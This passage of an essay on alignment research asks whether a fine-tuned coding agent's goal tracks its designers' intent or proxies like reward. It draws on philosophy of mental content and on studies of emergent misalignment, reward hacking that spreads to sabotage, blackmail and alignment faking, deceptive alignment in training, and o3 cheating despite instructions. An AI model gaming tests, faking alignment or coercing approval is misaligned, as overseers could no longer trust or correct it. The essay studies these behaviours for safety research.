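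Marks and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that they had not noticed the persona model becoming a worse guide during 2025, when this later training grew a great deal, but that it could plausibly become much less useful. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* makes a more pessimistic argument that applies even if the persona model is roughly true today. Pretraining text contains no examples of real superintelligent AI, so an AI trained to that level would have to extrapolate how its persona would behave, and the result might not be what humanity would want on reflection. This objection applies more strongly to relying on a persona's good character than to relying on a concept of intent, because an agent can ask people what they want, though it would still have to care about the answer.

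### Insecure code that somebody asked for

Two experiments tested whether the effect of training on a behaviour depends on whether anyone wanted it. In the first, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on coding tasks in which the assistant always wrote insecure code that the user had not asked for, and gave no warning. These models went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

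Betley and colleagues also trained two sets of models for comparison. One set learned from secure answers to the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure answers, but the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither set became broadly misaligned. Since the insecure answers were identical, the difference must have come from the requests.

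The persona model explains this. Writing insecure code for somebody who asked for it is evidence of helpfulness, while slipping it into their program is evidence of malice or carelessness. The arithmetic of training suggests a second explanation. When a network learns to copy an example, the gradient for a state's weight is (1 − p)·Δ, where p is the probability the network already gives to the example. Suppose a model would write insecure code 5% of the time unprompted and 90% of the time on request. Then 1 − p is 0.95 for unprompted code and 0.1 for requested code. A state linked to malice would gain much less influence from the requested code, because the model's habit of doing what users ask already accounts for most of the response.

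Dubiński and colleagues later found that the request had not prevented the damage entirely. They trained seven versions of GPT-4.1 on the requested insecure code and asked each one eight general questions, such as how to make money quickly. The models gave almost no misaligned answers when asked in the ordinary way. When the researchers added that the answer was for a class and for legitimate purposes only, as in the training requests, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Versions trained on secure code gave almost none either way, and GPT-4o trained on the requested insecure code gave only 0.3%. At least in GPT-4.1, then, training had let some undesirable state influence the model's answers, but only in conversations that resembled the training data.

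### Permission to cheat

The second experiment, published by Anthropic in November 2025, used reinforcement learning, so it is closer to the case of the coding agent. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes how the researchers trained models on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. The models learned to cheat, and this spread to much worse behaviour, including sabotaging safety research and pretending to be aligned. When the training instructions said that such cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still learned to cheat, but the worse behaviour did not follow.

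Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with a smaller open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat, and trained it five times under each set of instructions. They then put the trained models in situations where they could, for example, blackmail somebody to stop a monitoring system from being installed, or frame a colleague to expand their own trading programme. When the training instructions didn't permit cheating, the runs that learned to cheat had overall misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36. With permission, the scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

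The worked example shows why permission could matter so much. If the designers tell the agent that in this exercise they want the tests to pass by any means, the intent state favours B in the ten flawed episodes, and B earns the reward. Those episodes now add 2.5 to the gradient for w_i instead of subtracting it, so cheating strengthens the agent's concern for what its designers want. The total gradient for w_i is then 25, the same as for w_t.

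Suppose the permission then ends and the agent meets another wrong test. If the two states are equally strong, they cancel out and the agent is as likely to be honest as to cheat. If the intent state is three times as strong, the agent will usually be honest, and further training with permission makes honesty more likely. Further training without permission would eventually have made honesty less likely. This assumes that the intent state responds to the permission and nothing else in the instructions explains the difference.

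Jose and Stastny challenged that assumption by trying to give the model the same belief before reinforcement learning. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents saying that reward hacking helps developers find and repair weaknesses. The model then described such cheating favourably, defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating. Yet when it learned to cheat without permission in the prompt, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than those of models not trained on the documents. Permission in the prompt generally still helped, though one version worked unreliably.

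Such documents can affect later learning, so the failure had some other cause. In another test, Jose and Stastny used documents to link cheating with judging actions by their consequences, and a model that then learned to cheat reasoned more in that way. They suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than override the old one between cheating and bad character.

It is also unclear how widely permission works. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by researchers at AISI, that found no measurable benefit. Dubiński and colleagues found that the wording of the permission can become a trigger for misaligned answers. They instructed GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, trained it to do so, and then asked it unrelated questions under the same instructions. It gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own false answers and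 21.6% after training on another model's. Reinforcement learning uses a model's own answers, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to it.

Both original experiments suggest that what training recruits depends on what the model believes people want. The documents show that this belief can't simply be equated with what the model says when asked. A model may have one state that determines its opinions about cheating and another, active while it works on a task, that tracks what the person giving the instructions wants. The documents could have changed the first without much affecting the second, and only the second could gain influence when cheating earned a reward.

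## Whether the content is intent or something that went with it in training

Suppose the company removes every flawed test before fine-tuning the coding agent. In each remaining task, the honest program is what the designers want, what they would approve of if they read it, and what will earn the reward. Fine-tuning gives some internal state control over the code, and the agent writes honest programs. According to premise 3, this state is about what the designers want. But during training the state occurred just as reliably with what they would approve of and with what would earn the reward, and perhaps with certain words in the task descriptions.

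The state's content determines what would count as a mistake. Suppose a later test is faulty and the state again favours the honest program. The state is correct if it is about what the designers want, but wrong if it is about what will earn the reward.

### Two problems for causal theories

On the simplest causal theory of content, a state is about whatever causes it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cats usually cause a certain state in Joan, but one day a small fox causes it. We would like to say that Joan has mistaken a fox for a cat. But if the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about cats or small foxes, and Joan is right. On this theory nobody could ever be wrong, because every new cause would become part of the content. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem (a disjunction is a statement with "or" in it).

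The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a related problem, that of distal content, which is content about a thing in the world rather than the nearer signals we detect it by. A dog causes a state in someone's brain by way of reflected light and an image on the retina, so it is unclear why the state is about the dog and not the image. People clearly represent distant things. Someone who sees a chair across the room walks over and sits on it, which would make no sense if they represented only a pattern of light. In the coding agent's case, the causal chain runs from the designers' wishes to the description they write, then to the words the network reads and the activations those words produce.

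*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies these problems to neural networks. Different networks often organise their activations in similar ways, and some researchers have suggested this is because the networks are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren object that such similarities cannot show what any state represents, because each state correlates with many things. They also cite a proof that the number of possible chance correlations between activations and a given property grows with the size of the network. A correlation with intent is therefore weaker evidence in a larger network, unless researchers correct for this.

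A fictional bank program called SmartCredit illustrates how a proxy can enter through the training data. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine that it gives a customer, Lucie, a score of 550, and they ask what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank answers that the programmers trained the network to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. But that would equally support the view that 550 predicts what an assessor would have said about Lucie. If the assessors were always right, the training data fit both interpretations equally well.

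### What the bacteria and the frog represent

Dretske discussed the problem of distal content in "Misrepresentation" (1986), using ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that tiny magnets inside the bacteria point them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into sediment with little oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. This looks like a simple natural error, in which the magnets misrepresent where it is safe to go. But we could also describe the magnets' function as indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, which they do correctly even near the bar magnet. Dretske concluded that nothing in his theory up to that point favoured either description.

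The other standard example is a frog, which flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Fodor asked what we should say if all the flies in the frog's surroundings, and only the flies, were small, dark, moving things. Natural selection could not then have favoured detecting one over detecting the other. Such a perfect overlap is unrealistic for frogs, but it occurs in the coding agent's training once the company has removed the flawed tests.

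Millikan and Karen Neander disagree about what the frog's state represents. Millikan says it represents frog food, because that is what the tongue-flicking mechanism needed in order to do the frog any good. Neander holds that natural selection can only have favoured responses to properties that affect the frog's visual system. A fly's nutritional value has no effect on the frog's eye, so she concludes that the state represents something small, dark and moving. By the same reasoning, Millikan would presumably say that the bacteria's magnets represent oxygen-free water, and Neander that they represent the magnetic field. Dretske's argument about the bacteria seems to make what the frog's state represents indeterminate too, provided the frog has only one fixed way of detecting prey.

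On Millikan's theory, what the coding agent's state represents depends on what the parts of the network that write the code needed. Training preserved those parts because they earned rewards. The frog's state represents food, rather than "whatever increases my fitness", because food explains *how* snapping at things increased the frog's fitness. Likewise, the agent's state should represent whatever explains how its programs earned rewards, rather than "what will earn the reward". But there are two good explanations. The programs passed the tests, and they did what the designers wanted, which is why they passed.

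Millikan's reply to another objection makes it harder to deny that a coding agent's state represents what the tests accept. Critics pointed out that an infected fly does a frog no good, so her theory seemed to imply that the frog's state represents *uninfected* food. She replied that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about infection, so its visual system cannot have the function of tracking it. A coding agent, however, can often read the test files, so the same reply would not rule out the tests.

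Neander's theory is more favourable to premise 3. A reward comes after the state that led to it, so it cannot have caused that state, but the designers' wishes can have caused it through the description they wrote. However, her theory covers only perception, and thoughts can be about things that didn't cause them. People can think about tomorrow, and a network could presumably think about future rewards. Another critic objects that even in perception, we judge distance partly from visual cues that correlate with distance but aren't causally connected to it.

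Manolo Martínez's view of the frog may offer the best argument for premise 3. Martínez holds that the frog's state represents roughly a fly, because that is the natural kind that explains why the relevant properties so often occur together. In the coding agent's training, a certain description, the designers' approval and a reward occur together because the designers wanted something. They wrote the description to express it and the tests to check for it. By the same reasoning, the agent's state would represent the designers' intent. It would then have a definite content even though training never separated intent from its proxies. But this would not guarantee that the agent stays honest when a faulty test appears.

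### A list of signals that never closes

A second way of detecting something does not by itself solve the problem of distal content. If the bacteria could also sense fading light, their state might still represent "magnetic north or reduced light" rather than the lack of oxygen. Dretske thought a creature could escape the problem if it could keep learning new signals. Garson defends this answer in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* with the example of a kangaroo rat that recognises rattlesnakes by sight and sound.

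1. A snake can set off the rat's state R by its look or by its sound. R is not about the look, because the sound sets it off just as well, and it is not about the sound for the same reason.
2. R might still be about "that look or that sound".
3. But the rat can learn that a certain smell also goes with snakes, and it can go on adding signals in this way. No fixed list includes every signal that will set off R during the rat's life.
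4. The snake stays the same while the list grows, so R is about the snake.

One might reply that the list is finite on any given day, so R could be about today's list. Garson answers that a state's content follows from the function of the mechanism that produces it. Kangaroo rats have a mechanism for responding to whatever signals their learning adds, but no mechanism with the function of responding to one particular list.

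Philosophers have disputed Dretske's answer at least since Barry Loewer discussed it in 1987. One objection is that an open list is still a list of nearby signals. R could be about any signal the rat has learned, or could learn, to associate with R. We could specify these signals as the ones that tend to come before a bite, which would answer a defender who says we need to mention snakes to specify them. The list would then be unified by what drives the learning, which for the coding agent is the reward.

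Peter Schulte proposed a different solution, based on constancy mechanisms, which keep a representation steady while the sensory input changes. As a tennis ball comes towards you, its image on your retina grows, but the ball does not seem to get bigger. The state that tracks the ball's size therefore does not correspond to any one image. To rule out the possibility that the state represents a long list of images, Schulte added that a perceptual state represents its "most natural (least disjunctive) normal cause". Garson finds this ad hoc, since it solves the disjunction problem by forbidding disjunctions. He also argues that constancy mechanisms are only a special case of a process Dretske had described, which turns many different inputs into one state.

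Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replied that Garson's criticisms fail but that Dretske's solution faces two other problems. He called one "the empirical problem", presumably because some creatures that perceive distant things may be unable to learn new signals in the required way. The other is "the problem of changing response functions". If a snake detector gains a new function each time it starts responding to a new smell, it may have no single function that persists through these changes.

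The empirical problem seems less serious for language models, because pretraining teaches them new signals. Even after release, when the weights no longer change, a user can tell the agent that "looks great" in this team's messages means the work needs redoing, and the agent can interpret later messages that way. The problem of changing functions may be more serious, because fine-tuning changes what training selects the network's states for.

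### What the many routes can and cannot exclude

A pretrained concept of intent fits Dretske's description well. A network can infer what people want from an explicit instruction, an irritated tone, a comment that calls a line of code a temporary fix, or the fact that a demonstration starts in an hour. Kwon's probe detected wishes in phrasings that were not in its training data. Such a state is therefore unlikely to be about particular words in the prompt, just as R is not about a particular rattle.

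But the argument does not count against approval or reward as the content of the state. Both are as far removed from the words of the prompt as intent is, and a network can detect them by just as many routes. If a customer's tone is evidence that they want a short answer, it is also evidence that they would approve of one and, during training, that a short answer will be rewarded. As long as the three always coincide, any new signal the network learns for one is also a signal for the others. More routes make it less likely that the state is about any particular signal, but they don't help determine whether it is about intent, approval or reward.

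Garson distinguishes two problems about what a state represents. The distality problem is about which *object* the state represents, such as whether a toad's state represents a worm or the worm's image on the toad's retina. The "vertical" problem is about which *property* the state attributes to that object. Even if the toad's state is about the worm, it might represent it as a worm, as something to eat, or as something long and thin that moves lengthwise. Garson argues that a solution to the distality problem does not have to solve the vertical problem. This is a fair defence of Dretske, but it does little to support premise 3. We can grant that the coding agent's state is about a program, but we still need to know whether it represents the program as wanted, as likely to please, or as likely to earn a reward.

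Schulte has a rule that would settle some vertical cases. He imagines insects that turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that evolved to snap only at red insects because they need potassium. The toad's state could represent an insect as red or as rich in potassium. Schulte chooses red, because the colour is the more immediate cause of the state. For the coding agent, this rule might favour the literal instruction over the wish behind it, since the wish affects the agent only through what people say and do.

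A theory that is supposed to explain content without relying on anyone's intentions cannot settle the matter by pointing out that the designers meant the agent to learn to do what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Fodor's objection to a similar move. Suppose a teacher trains a student to have a certain state in response to dogs, and just after the last lesson the student sees a fox, which also produces the state. A fox would have produced it during the last lesson too, if one had walked past. The student could have learned "dog" and now be mistaken, or could have learned "dog or fox" and be right. The theory cannot choose "dog" on the grounds that the teacher meant dogs, because that relies on the teacher's intentions. Fodor also doubted that there is a principled point at which learning ends and mistakes begin.

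Appealing to intentions is less obviously illegitimate for artificial systems. Nicholas Shea's theory of representation, for example, allows a system's functions to come from its design. But if the designers' hopes were enough to determine the content, every company that hoped for an intent-aligned goal would succeed by definition, even if its agent went on to add the line about 7.

### The coin at the end of the level

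Two goals can lead to the same behaviour throughout training, so people may not notice that they differ. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made the agents more likely to go for it.

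The original agents run past a coin in plain view, so it is natural to conclude that their goal was to reach the end. But because touching the coin earned every reward, Millikan's theory might imply that their goal was the coin, which is hard to accept. The theory denies that the kimu want to see red for the same kind of reason.

Later work on language models has distinguished between possible goals by changing what a model believes. Højmark and colleagues used this method to find that the late o3 checkpoint mostly put the grader's supposed preferences above those of OpenAI's leadership. The method was not possible with the CoinRun agents, which had no beliefs about their designers for a document to change. They also had no concept of a coin before training, because they started from random weights.

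### A concept with an earlier history

Dretske treated the rat's state as only an indicator until conditioning recruited it. But pretraining has already strengthened the influence of a language model's concept of intent on which words the network predicts. If recruitment gives a state content, the concept may have had content before fine-tuning began.

In text, intent often differs from proxies such as approval and reward, even if they never differ in fine-tuning. In a novel, for example, a builder might hide a crack in a wall under fresh paint. The owner praises the work and pays the bill, then finds the crack after a storm and is furious. To predict both the praise and the fury, a network has to distinguish what the owner wanted from what the owner approved of and paid for. Pretraining could therefore give the network separate states for intent, approval and reward. If so, these states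 differ in content even if intent, approval and reward coincide in every fine-tuning task.

The simplest view is that the concept of intent keeps its content during fine-tuning. People often use old concepts in new desires. Someone who learned about whales from books and later comes to want to protect them has a desire about whales, even though the concept played no part in their desires before. Du and colleagues found that a short run of reinforcement learning left a small model's features largely unchanged, which gives this view weak support.

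If the recruited state inherited its content, premise 3 would still hold, but its justification would be different. Pretraining would have made the state about intent, and fine-tuning would only have given it a new use. The inherited content would also be fairly general, about what a person wants done, so something else would have to direct it at the designers.

Evolution suggests that a new use can also *replace* an old function. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, penguins' flippers no longer have the function of flight, although natural selection favoured their ancestors' forelimbs for flying. Some philosophers therefore hold that recent selection determines a thing's function. For a fine-tuned network, the most recent selection is fine-tuning, so the concept of intent might now be about whatever fine-tuning selected it for tracking. Even then, the concept need not be about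 reward. If intent and reward always coincided in fine-tuning, the recent selection did not favour tracking one over the other, which is the same problem as in Fodor's frog example.

Replacement also requires that selection for the old function has stopped. A trait can keep its function while selection still removes harmful changes to it, and something similar may happen in a network. Developers often penalise a model during reinforcement learning for departing from its pretrained behaviour, which tends to preserve what its states did before. The agent also still needs to understand its users to complete its tasks. Replacement is more plausible after a very long training run that changes what makes the state active. Researchers could test for this by giving the fine-tuned network the story of the builder. If the state still distinguishes what the owner wanted from what the owner praised,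 it has probably kept its old content.

Some philosophers would accept that the content is indeterminate. Daniel Dennett sees no problem with this in cases like the frog's. Another defender of indeterminacy compares it to vagueness and argues that it does not extend to human beliefs and desires. Indeterminacy does little harm in the frog's case, because the frog gets fed whether its state is about flies or about small, dark, moving things. But for the coding agent, different programs would satisfy the possible contents when a test is wrong. If there is no fact about which content the state has, then premise 3 is false, and so is the claim that the agent wants only reward.

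On Buckner's view, a state is about whatever it would probably come to indicate better as the creature corrects its own errors. For example, an animal that mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers. When they do not appear, it adjusts what it counts as a duck. Even though decoys still fool the animal, its state is about ducks because such adjustments help it track ducks better.

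Buckner looks ahead partly because Dretske's theory faces a dilemma. If a state has to correlate perfectly with its content during learning, the state cannot be wrong until the animal leaves the setting where it learned. If the correlation can be imperfect, the theory gives no way to choose among the many contents that fit.

For a language model, Buckner's answer seems to depend on which errors the network would go on correcting. Predicting more text should bring the concept closer to what people want, since a network that confused wanting with approving would fail to predict the owner's fury. Further reinforcement learning with imperfect tests could bring it closer to what the tests accept. The concepts in two identical networks might then differ in content because their companies planned to train them differently. Buckner could avoid this odd result by replying that the agent must detect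 the errors itself, whereas a test script belongs to the company. But a released agent whose weights never change may then be unable to revise the concept, and it would be unclear how the theory applies to it.

Inheritance seems the most plausible of these views where fine-tuning has not much changed what activates the concept, because the concept keeps its old role alongside the new one. But if pretraining leaves the network with separate states for intent, approval and reward, all three favour the honest program in every task with a correct test, so fine-tuning strengthens them all. The agent could end up with one concept that is about what its designers want and influences its code, and another that is about what will earn the reward. When the first wrong test appears, the agent will write the honest function only if the concept of intent has more influence than the states that favour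 the extra line.

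## Proposals to make a learned concept the goal on purpose

Ordinary fine-tuning strengthens every state that favoured the rewarded program, so a company that relies on it cannot be sure which state will control the system when a test is wrong. Several researchers have proposed choosing the concept deliberately. A company might arrange training so that the concept of intent gains control before other states do, or it might find the concept inside the network and connect it to the system's plans by hand. Either method would create a value pointer, a link that makes the system's goal refer to a concept in its own model of the world, so nobody would have to write out a definition of what people want. But a machine's model of the world may not contain anything for a human goal to refer to.

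### The pointers problem

People mostly care about things they infer rather than sense. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) describes human values as a function of latent variables, the parts of a model that stand for things nobody observes directly, such as other people's happiness. People also care about the real state of these things, not just their own estimate. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago has had a happy life, even though they will never find out.

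An AI that learned only from people's judgements could easily get this wrong. In Wentworth's example, the AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. A genocide is taking place in one world, but the pictures don't show it, so people rank that world as high as a peaceful one. When mass graves do appear, usually in pictures of news broadcasts, people rank those worlds low. The AI may conclude that people want such killings kept out of the news.

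The obvious remedy, having the AI pursue the things themselves, is difficult because those things are latent variables in a person's model and may match nothing outside it. For example, it is unclear what the AI should do for a person who wants ghosts to be happy. Wentworth's pointers problem is to specify what in the world, or in another system's model, corresponds to the variables in a person's model, and what "corresponds" means. An AI that adopted the person's model would make bad predictions wherever that model is wrong, but a better model might not contain the thing the person cares about.

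*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Abram Demski, 2021) gives an example in which both models are reasonable. People usually describe depression as one hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose a patient thinks of it in the first way and wants it gone, while the AI's model contains only poor sleep, low mood, tiredness and withdrawal, each of which makes the others worse. A drug then removes the poor sleep and the tiredness. In the patient's model, whether the depression is still there is a further question, but the AI's model contains nothing beyond the four symptoms, and the AI already knows which of them remain. It could count the patient's wish as satisfied when most of the symptoms have gone, when the remaining ones no longer bring the others back, or when the patient reports being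 cured. Meeting the second criterion might take months of treatment, but the AI might meet the third just by persuading the patient that the depression is gone.

Wentworth treats this as a problem of translating between models. Demski doubts that a good translation always exists, and starts from the point of view of the person who wants help. A patient who couldn't follow a theory of depression might still trust a psychiatrist who had just won a Nobel Prize for it. Similarly, people could judge that an AI's model tracks what they care about better than their own does. They need to believe that the AI's estimate correlates with the truth. If the target were agreement with their own estimate, the AI could reach it by fooling them.

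Demski also describes what he calls a compressed pointer, which is close to an intent-aligned goal. A system can aim to cooperate with people before it has a full description of what they want, so its goal can be much simpler than theirs. This makes the mismatch between models less serious, because the coding agent can ask its designers what they mean by "easy to maintain". The new difficulty is that a system that aims to give people what they want, and is still unsure what that is, has a reason to make them want something easier.

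### Leaving the link to training

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how training might produce a value pointer without anyone choosing the concept. They asked how a learned system that makes plans to achieve its own goals could come to have goals that match its training objective. Training might build the objective directly into the system's goals. Alternatively, the system might first learn about the objective as a fact about its situation, and training might then change its goals to refer to that knowledge. They called this second possibility corrigible alignment.

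Here the training algorithm makes the selection, and the pointer leads to whatever the algorithm scores. Hubinger and colleagues noted that this need not be what the programmers intended. If the objective is to pass the tests, the coding agent could be corrigibly aligned and still add the line about 7. That error would at least show up whenever a test was wrong. A worse error might not show up during training at all, because the knowledge that makes a pointer possible also lets a system with a different goal act as if it were pursuing the training objective.

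In their example, a system crosses a small grid five times. The designers want it to go to corner A, but it wants to reach corner B. During the first two rounds, which are for training, the designers change its goal to A if it makes a wrong move. If it heads for B immediately, it gets there once. If it goes to A twice and waits for training to end, it gets to B three times. A system that understands this and cares about later rounds will behave perfectly in training. Hubinger and colleagues called this deceptive alignment. It removes most of the pressure to develop the pointer, since the system already scores well.

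In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Alex Turner (2022) proposed giving an AI system the right goal before it could pretend to have it. Turner chose making diamonds as the goal to avoid arguments about what people value. In Turner's scenario, the training succeeds if the AI ends up making a lot of diamonds, even if it kills everyone.

1. A network learns about the world by prediction and by imitating people, which should give it a concept of a diamond.
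2. The designers place it near a diamond and reward it for approaching. Its diamond concept is active at the time, so the update strengthens a simple rule: if there is a diamond nearby, approach it.
3. They penalise it for approaching a sapphire, five chairs, or a shiny white object that is not a diamond. If they can look inside the network, they adjust the cases until only the diamond feature separates the rewarded ones from the penalised ones.
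4. They set harder tasks, such as chess games and mazes, and put a diamond at the end of each, so that the same concept goes on earning the reward.
5. The system eventually understands its own training. It then protects its interest in diamonds, because plans that would change its goals lead to fewer of them.

Training selects the state that fits the cases the designers chose. At the second and third steps, the system knows nothing about training and cannot plan far ahead, so the designers should be able to spot a mistake from what it approaches.

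For the coding agent, the equivalent of the sapphire is a task with a wrong test on which the honest program earns the reward. In the earlier example of a hundred episodes, rewarding honesty in the ten flawed ones swaps the two gradients, giving the intent state 25 and the tests-pass state 20. But if a rater's approval determines the reward, a state that tracks approval also gets 25. Designers can easily tell a sapphire from a diamond, but to separate intent from approval, they need work that a rater approves of and nobody wants, and they have to score it correctly even though it fools the rater. They could plant the flaws themselves, but they would probably not think of every kind that a capable agent could hide.

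Nate Soares doubted that the training would produce a drive specifically for diamonds. Soares expected it to produce attachments to glittering things, to stones cut in certain ways, or to being near diamonds, and thought that tasks requiring thought would add goals unrelated to diamonds. Even the strongest drives might not survive the system's later reflection on them. A person who loudly enjoys mocking a rival group, and feels only faint unease about it, may still decide on reflection to stop. Turner replied that other drives would develop alongside the one for diamonds, not replace it, and that an agent that decides mainly by how many diamonds will result would not adopt new goals that produced fewer. This reply works if the diamond drive already mainly determines the system's decisions when reflection begins, which Soares doubted. Turner agreed that the drive might not form properly and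 that this was one of the main ways the plan could fail, but regarded it as a question for research.

A commenter on Turner's post argued that what a network learns first might matter little in the end. The plan needs a concept that gains control early and prevents others from replacing it later, but gradient descent strengthens every input that would have contributed to the result, and each update is small in a very large network. The earlier worked example partly supports this objection, since a strong intent state kept control only for a while, but the flawed tests in that example rewarded something else. Turner's tasks continue to reward the intended concept, so its early lead matters less as long as the designers keep getting the rewards right.

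### Choosing the concept from inside

A more direct approach is to edit the goal itself, without using rewards. In 2023 Steven Byrnes proposed this for a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, which would learn as a brain does. One part would build a model of the world, and another would assign a value to each thought. Byrnes compares the edit to hearing the person you most admire say that the moon is the best thing there is. Your beliefs about the moon would barely change, but thoughts involving it would become attractive, and you would be upset to hear of a plan to blow it up.

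Byrnes proposes making an AI's learned concept of human flourishing its goal. Engineers would play the AI videos, record its activations when someone says "human flourishing", and give that pattern an extremely high value. They would have to do this after the AI has learned the concept but before it is able and willing to stop them.

In this plan, the engineers select a pattern of activations, and they could easily select a neighbouring one by mistake, such as the pattern for a person saying "human flourishing", or for a person saying it in a video. Byrnes accepted this and suggested studying when the pattern is active and what it connects to before making the edit. If the engineers still chose the wrong pattern, they would find out from the AI's plans. Byrnes called the proposal mediocre and did not know whether it would lead to a good future, but had no strong reason to think it would fail.

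One of Byrnes's reasons for choosing flourishing over helpfulness also applies to intent. To find the activations for "I am being helpful", the engineers would have to catch the AI being sincerely helpful, and its actions alone cannot show whether it is pretending. A concept of what *somebody* wants is easier to find, because conversations and stories are full of people wanting things. Kwon's probes, for example, detected what a sender wanted from a reply. But the engineers would still have to connect this concept to the AI's own designers and to its own actions, and connecting it to the AI's actions would again require them to tell whether the AI is sincere.

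In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) proposed an edit called "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that the AI has concepts people can recognise and a general-purpose search process that accepts a goal and looks for plans to achieve it. Engineers would find both the search process and the AI's concept of the target, then rewire the search to aim at that concept. Wentworth guessed that the user's intention would be easier than human values to express in the AI's terms. Finding it would probably be more like writing a sentence in the AI's own language of concepts than picking one concept from a list.

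If this worked, people would set the goal directly, and the goals training happened to favour would no longer matter. All the risk would lie in the choice of target. Wentworth did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be fatal. With weaker systems, engineers might notice an error in the plans and retarget the search, which Wentworth expected them to do repeatedly during training anyway.

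Rohin Shah doubted that AI systems would contain a search process that anyone could retarget. A network that performs 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work lies in coming up with those plans, and changing the goal used to compare them would leave that work aimed at the old goal. Wentworth replied that a system can automatically generate shortcuts for finding plans from the problem itself. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a useful guide wherever the exit is. Another critic pointed to the chess program Stockfish, whose shortcuts are mostly about winning. Many of them would be useless if the goal were to keep as many pawns as possible. Wentworth accepted this for specialised systems, but thought that the dangerous ones would be general.

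Shah came to think the structure Wentworth had in mind was plausible, though he still didn't expect it. The disagreement matters for the coding agent. If the agent has learned thousands of separate habits that get tests to pass, with no central place for a goal, an engineer could find a perfect concept of intent and have nothing to connect it to.

Seth Herd argued in 2024 that these two edits belong to a wider family, which he called goals selected from learned knowledge. Suppose you want to teach an alien what kindness is. You could show it many examples and hope it doesn't conclude that you mean charity. If you could read its mind, you could instead wait until it was thinking of kindness and say "that!" Herd thought that reinforcement learning resembles the first method and that selecting a goal from learned concepts resembles the second.

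Herd's third example is to tell an agent built on a language model what its goal is. The person who writes the instruction selects the goal, and the words pick out the concept. Herd favoured a modest goal such as doing what people mean and checking with them, which leaves room to correct mistakes. The agent can also say how it understands the instruction, which would reveal some errors. But an instruction only gives the agent information, and whether the agent adopts it as a goal depends on what it already wants. When METR told o3 to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended, o3 kept cheating. Herd's first two examples could in principle change what an agent wants, but the third works only if the agent already cares about doing as people ask.

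### Pursuing an imperfect concept

Even if the engineers picked the right concept and connected it properly, its activations would be an imperfect guide. Some strange arrangement of matter might activate the diamond concept more strongly than any real diamond does, just as some peculiar images activate an image classifier more strongly than any photograph does. A powerful planner might then fill the world with that arrangement. Demski thinks this is why pointers have to be accurate, since an approximate version of what people value is almost never good enough once something optimises it hard.

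Turner answers with the example of spending time with friends. You could look for a plan that would trick your future self into being certain that you were with your friends. But you can predict that you would end up daydreaming alone, and you reject the plan because you want to see your friends. An agent that understood itself well enough to search for such tricks would reject them for the same reason. Byrnes similarly argues that somebody who loves the moon would not protect it by persuading themselves that "the moon" is a paper circle on the ceiling.

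These replies work against plans that the agent recognises as tricks, but they do not help if its concept fails to distinguish the real thing from the fake. A commenter on Byrnes's plan argued that you cannot value what you cannot perceive. Byrnes replied that people can care about the well-being of creatures too far away for light to reach us. The commenter then explained that the worry was about telling things apart. Someone who cannot distinguish a genuine smile from a forced one will in practice care about the shape of people's lips, however sincerely they mean to care about happiness. The coding agent can care about its designers' satisfaction without observing it, but it needs a concept that distinguishes a program they want from one that merely looks finished.

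A concept can also change after it becomes a goal. Turner expects reward to keep the diamond concept in use, because using it continues to lead to reward, and expects a more capable agent to preserve it deliberately. Turner leaves open what happens when the agent's picture of itself changes. A system that values being near diamonds may learn that it is a program running across many computers rather than a robot, which would make it unclear what "near" means.

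By 2025 Byrnes had become more pessimistic, and described the general problem as shaping an AI's desires too much or too little. A brain-like AI would continually update both its beliefs and its desires. If its desires keep updating, they fit the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes. An AI rewarded for positive feedback might learn to force people to give it, for example by kidnapping their families. The proposals to install a goal avoid this by stopping or limiting updates to the AI's desires. This keeps the desire fixed, but the concept it depends on may still change.

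Stopping early does not guarantee a good desire. Byrnes doubts that training teaches the simple, intended lesson first and the reward's quirks later. "Don't be misleading" is no simpler than "don't get caught being misleading", since both require the AI to model what the other person believes. The second is also more closely connected to what the AI can observe, the other person's annoyance. So the AI may learn the bad lesson first, and there may never be a right moment to stop.

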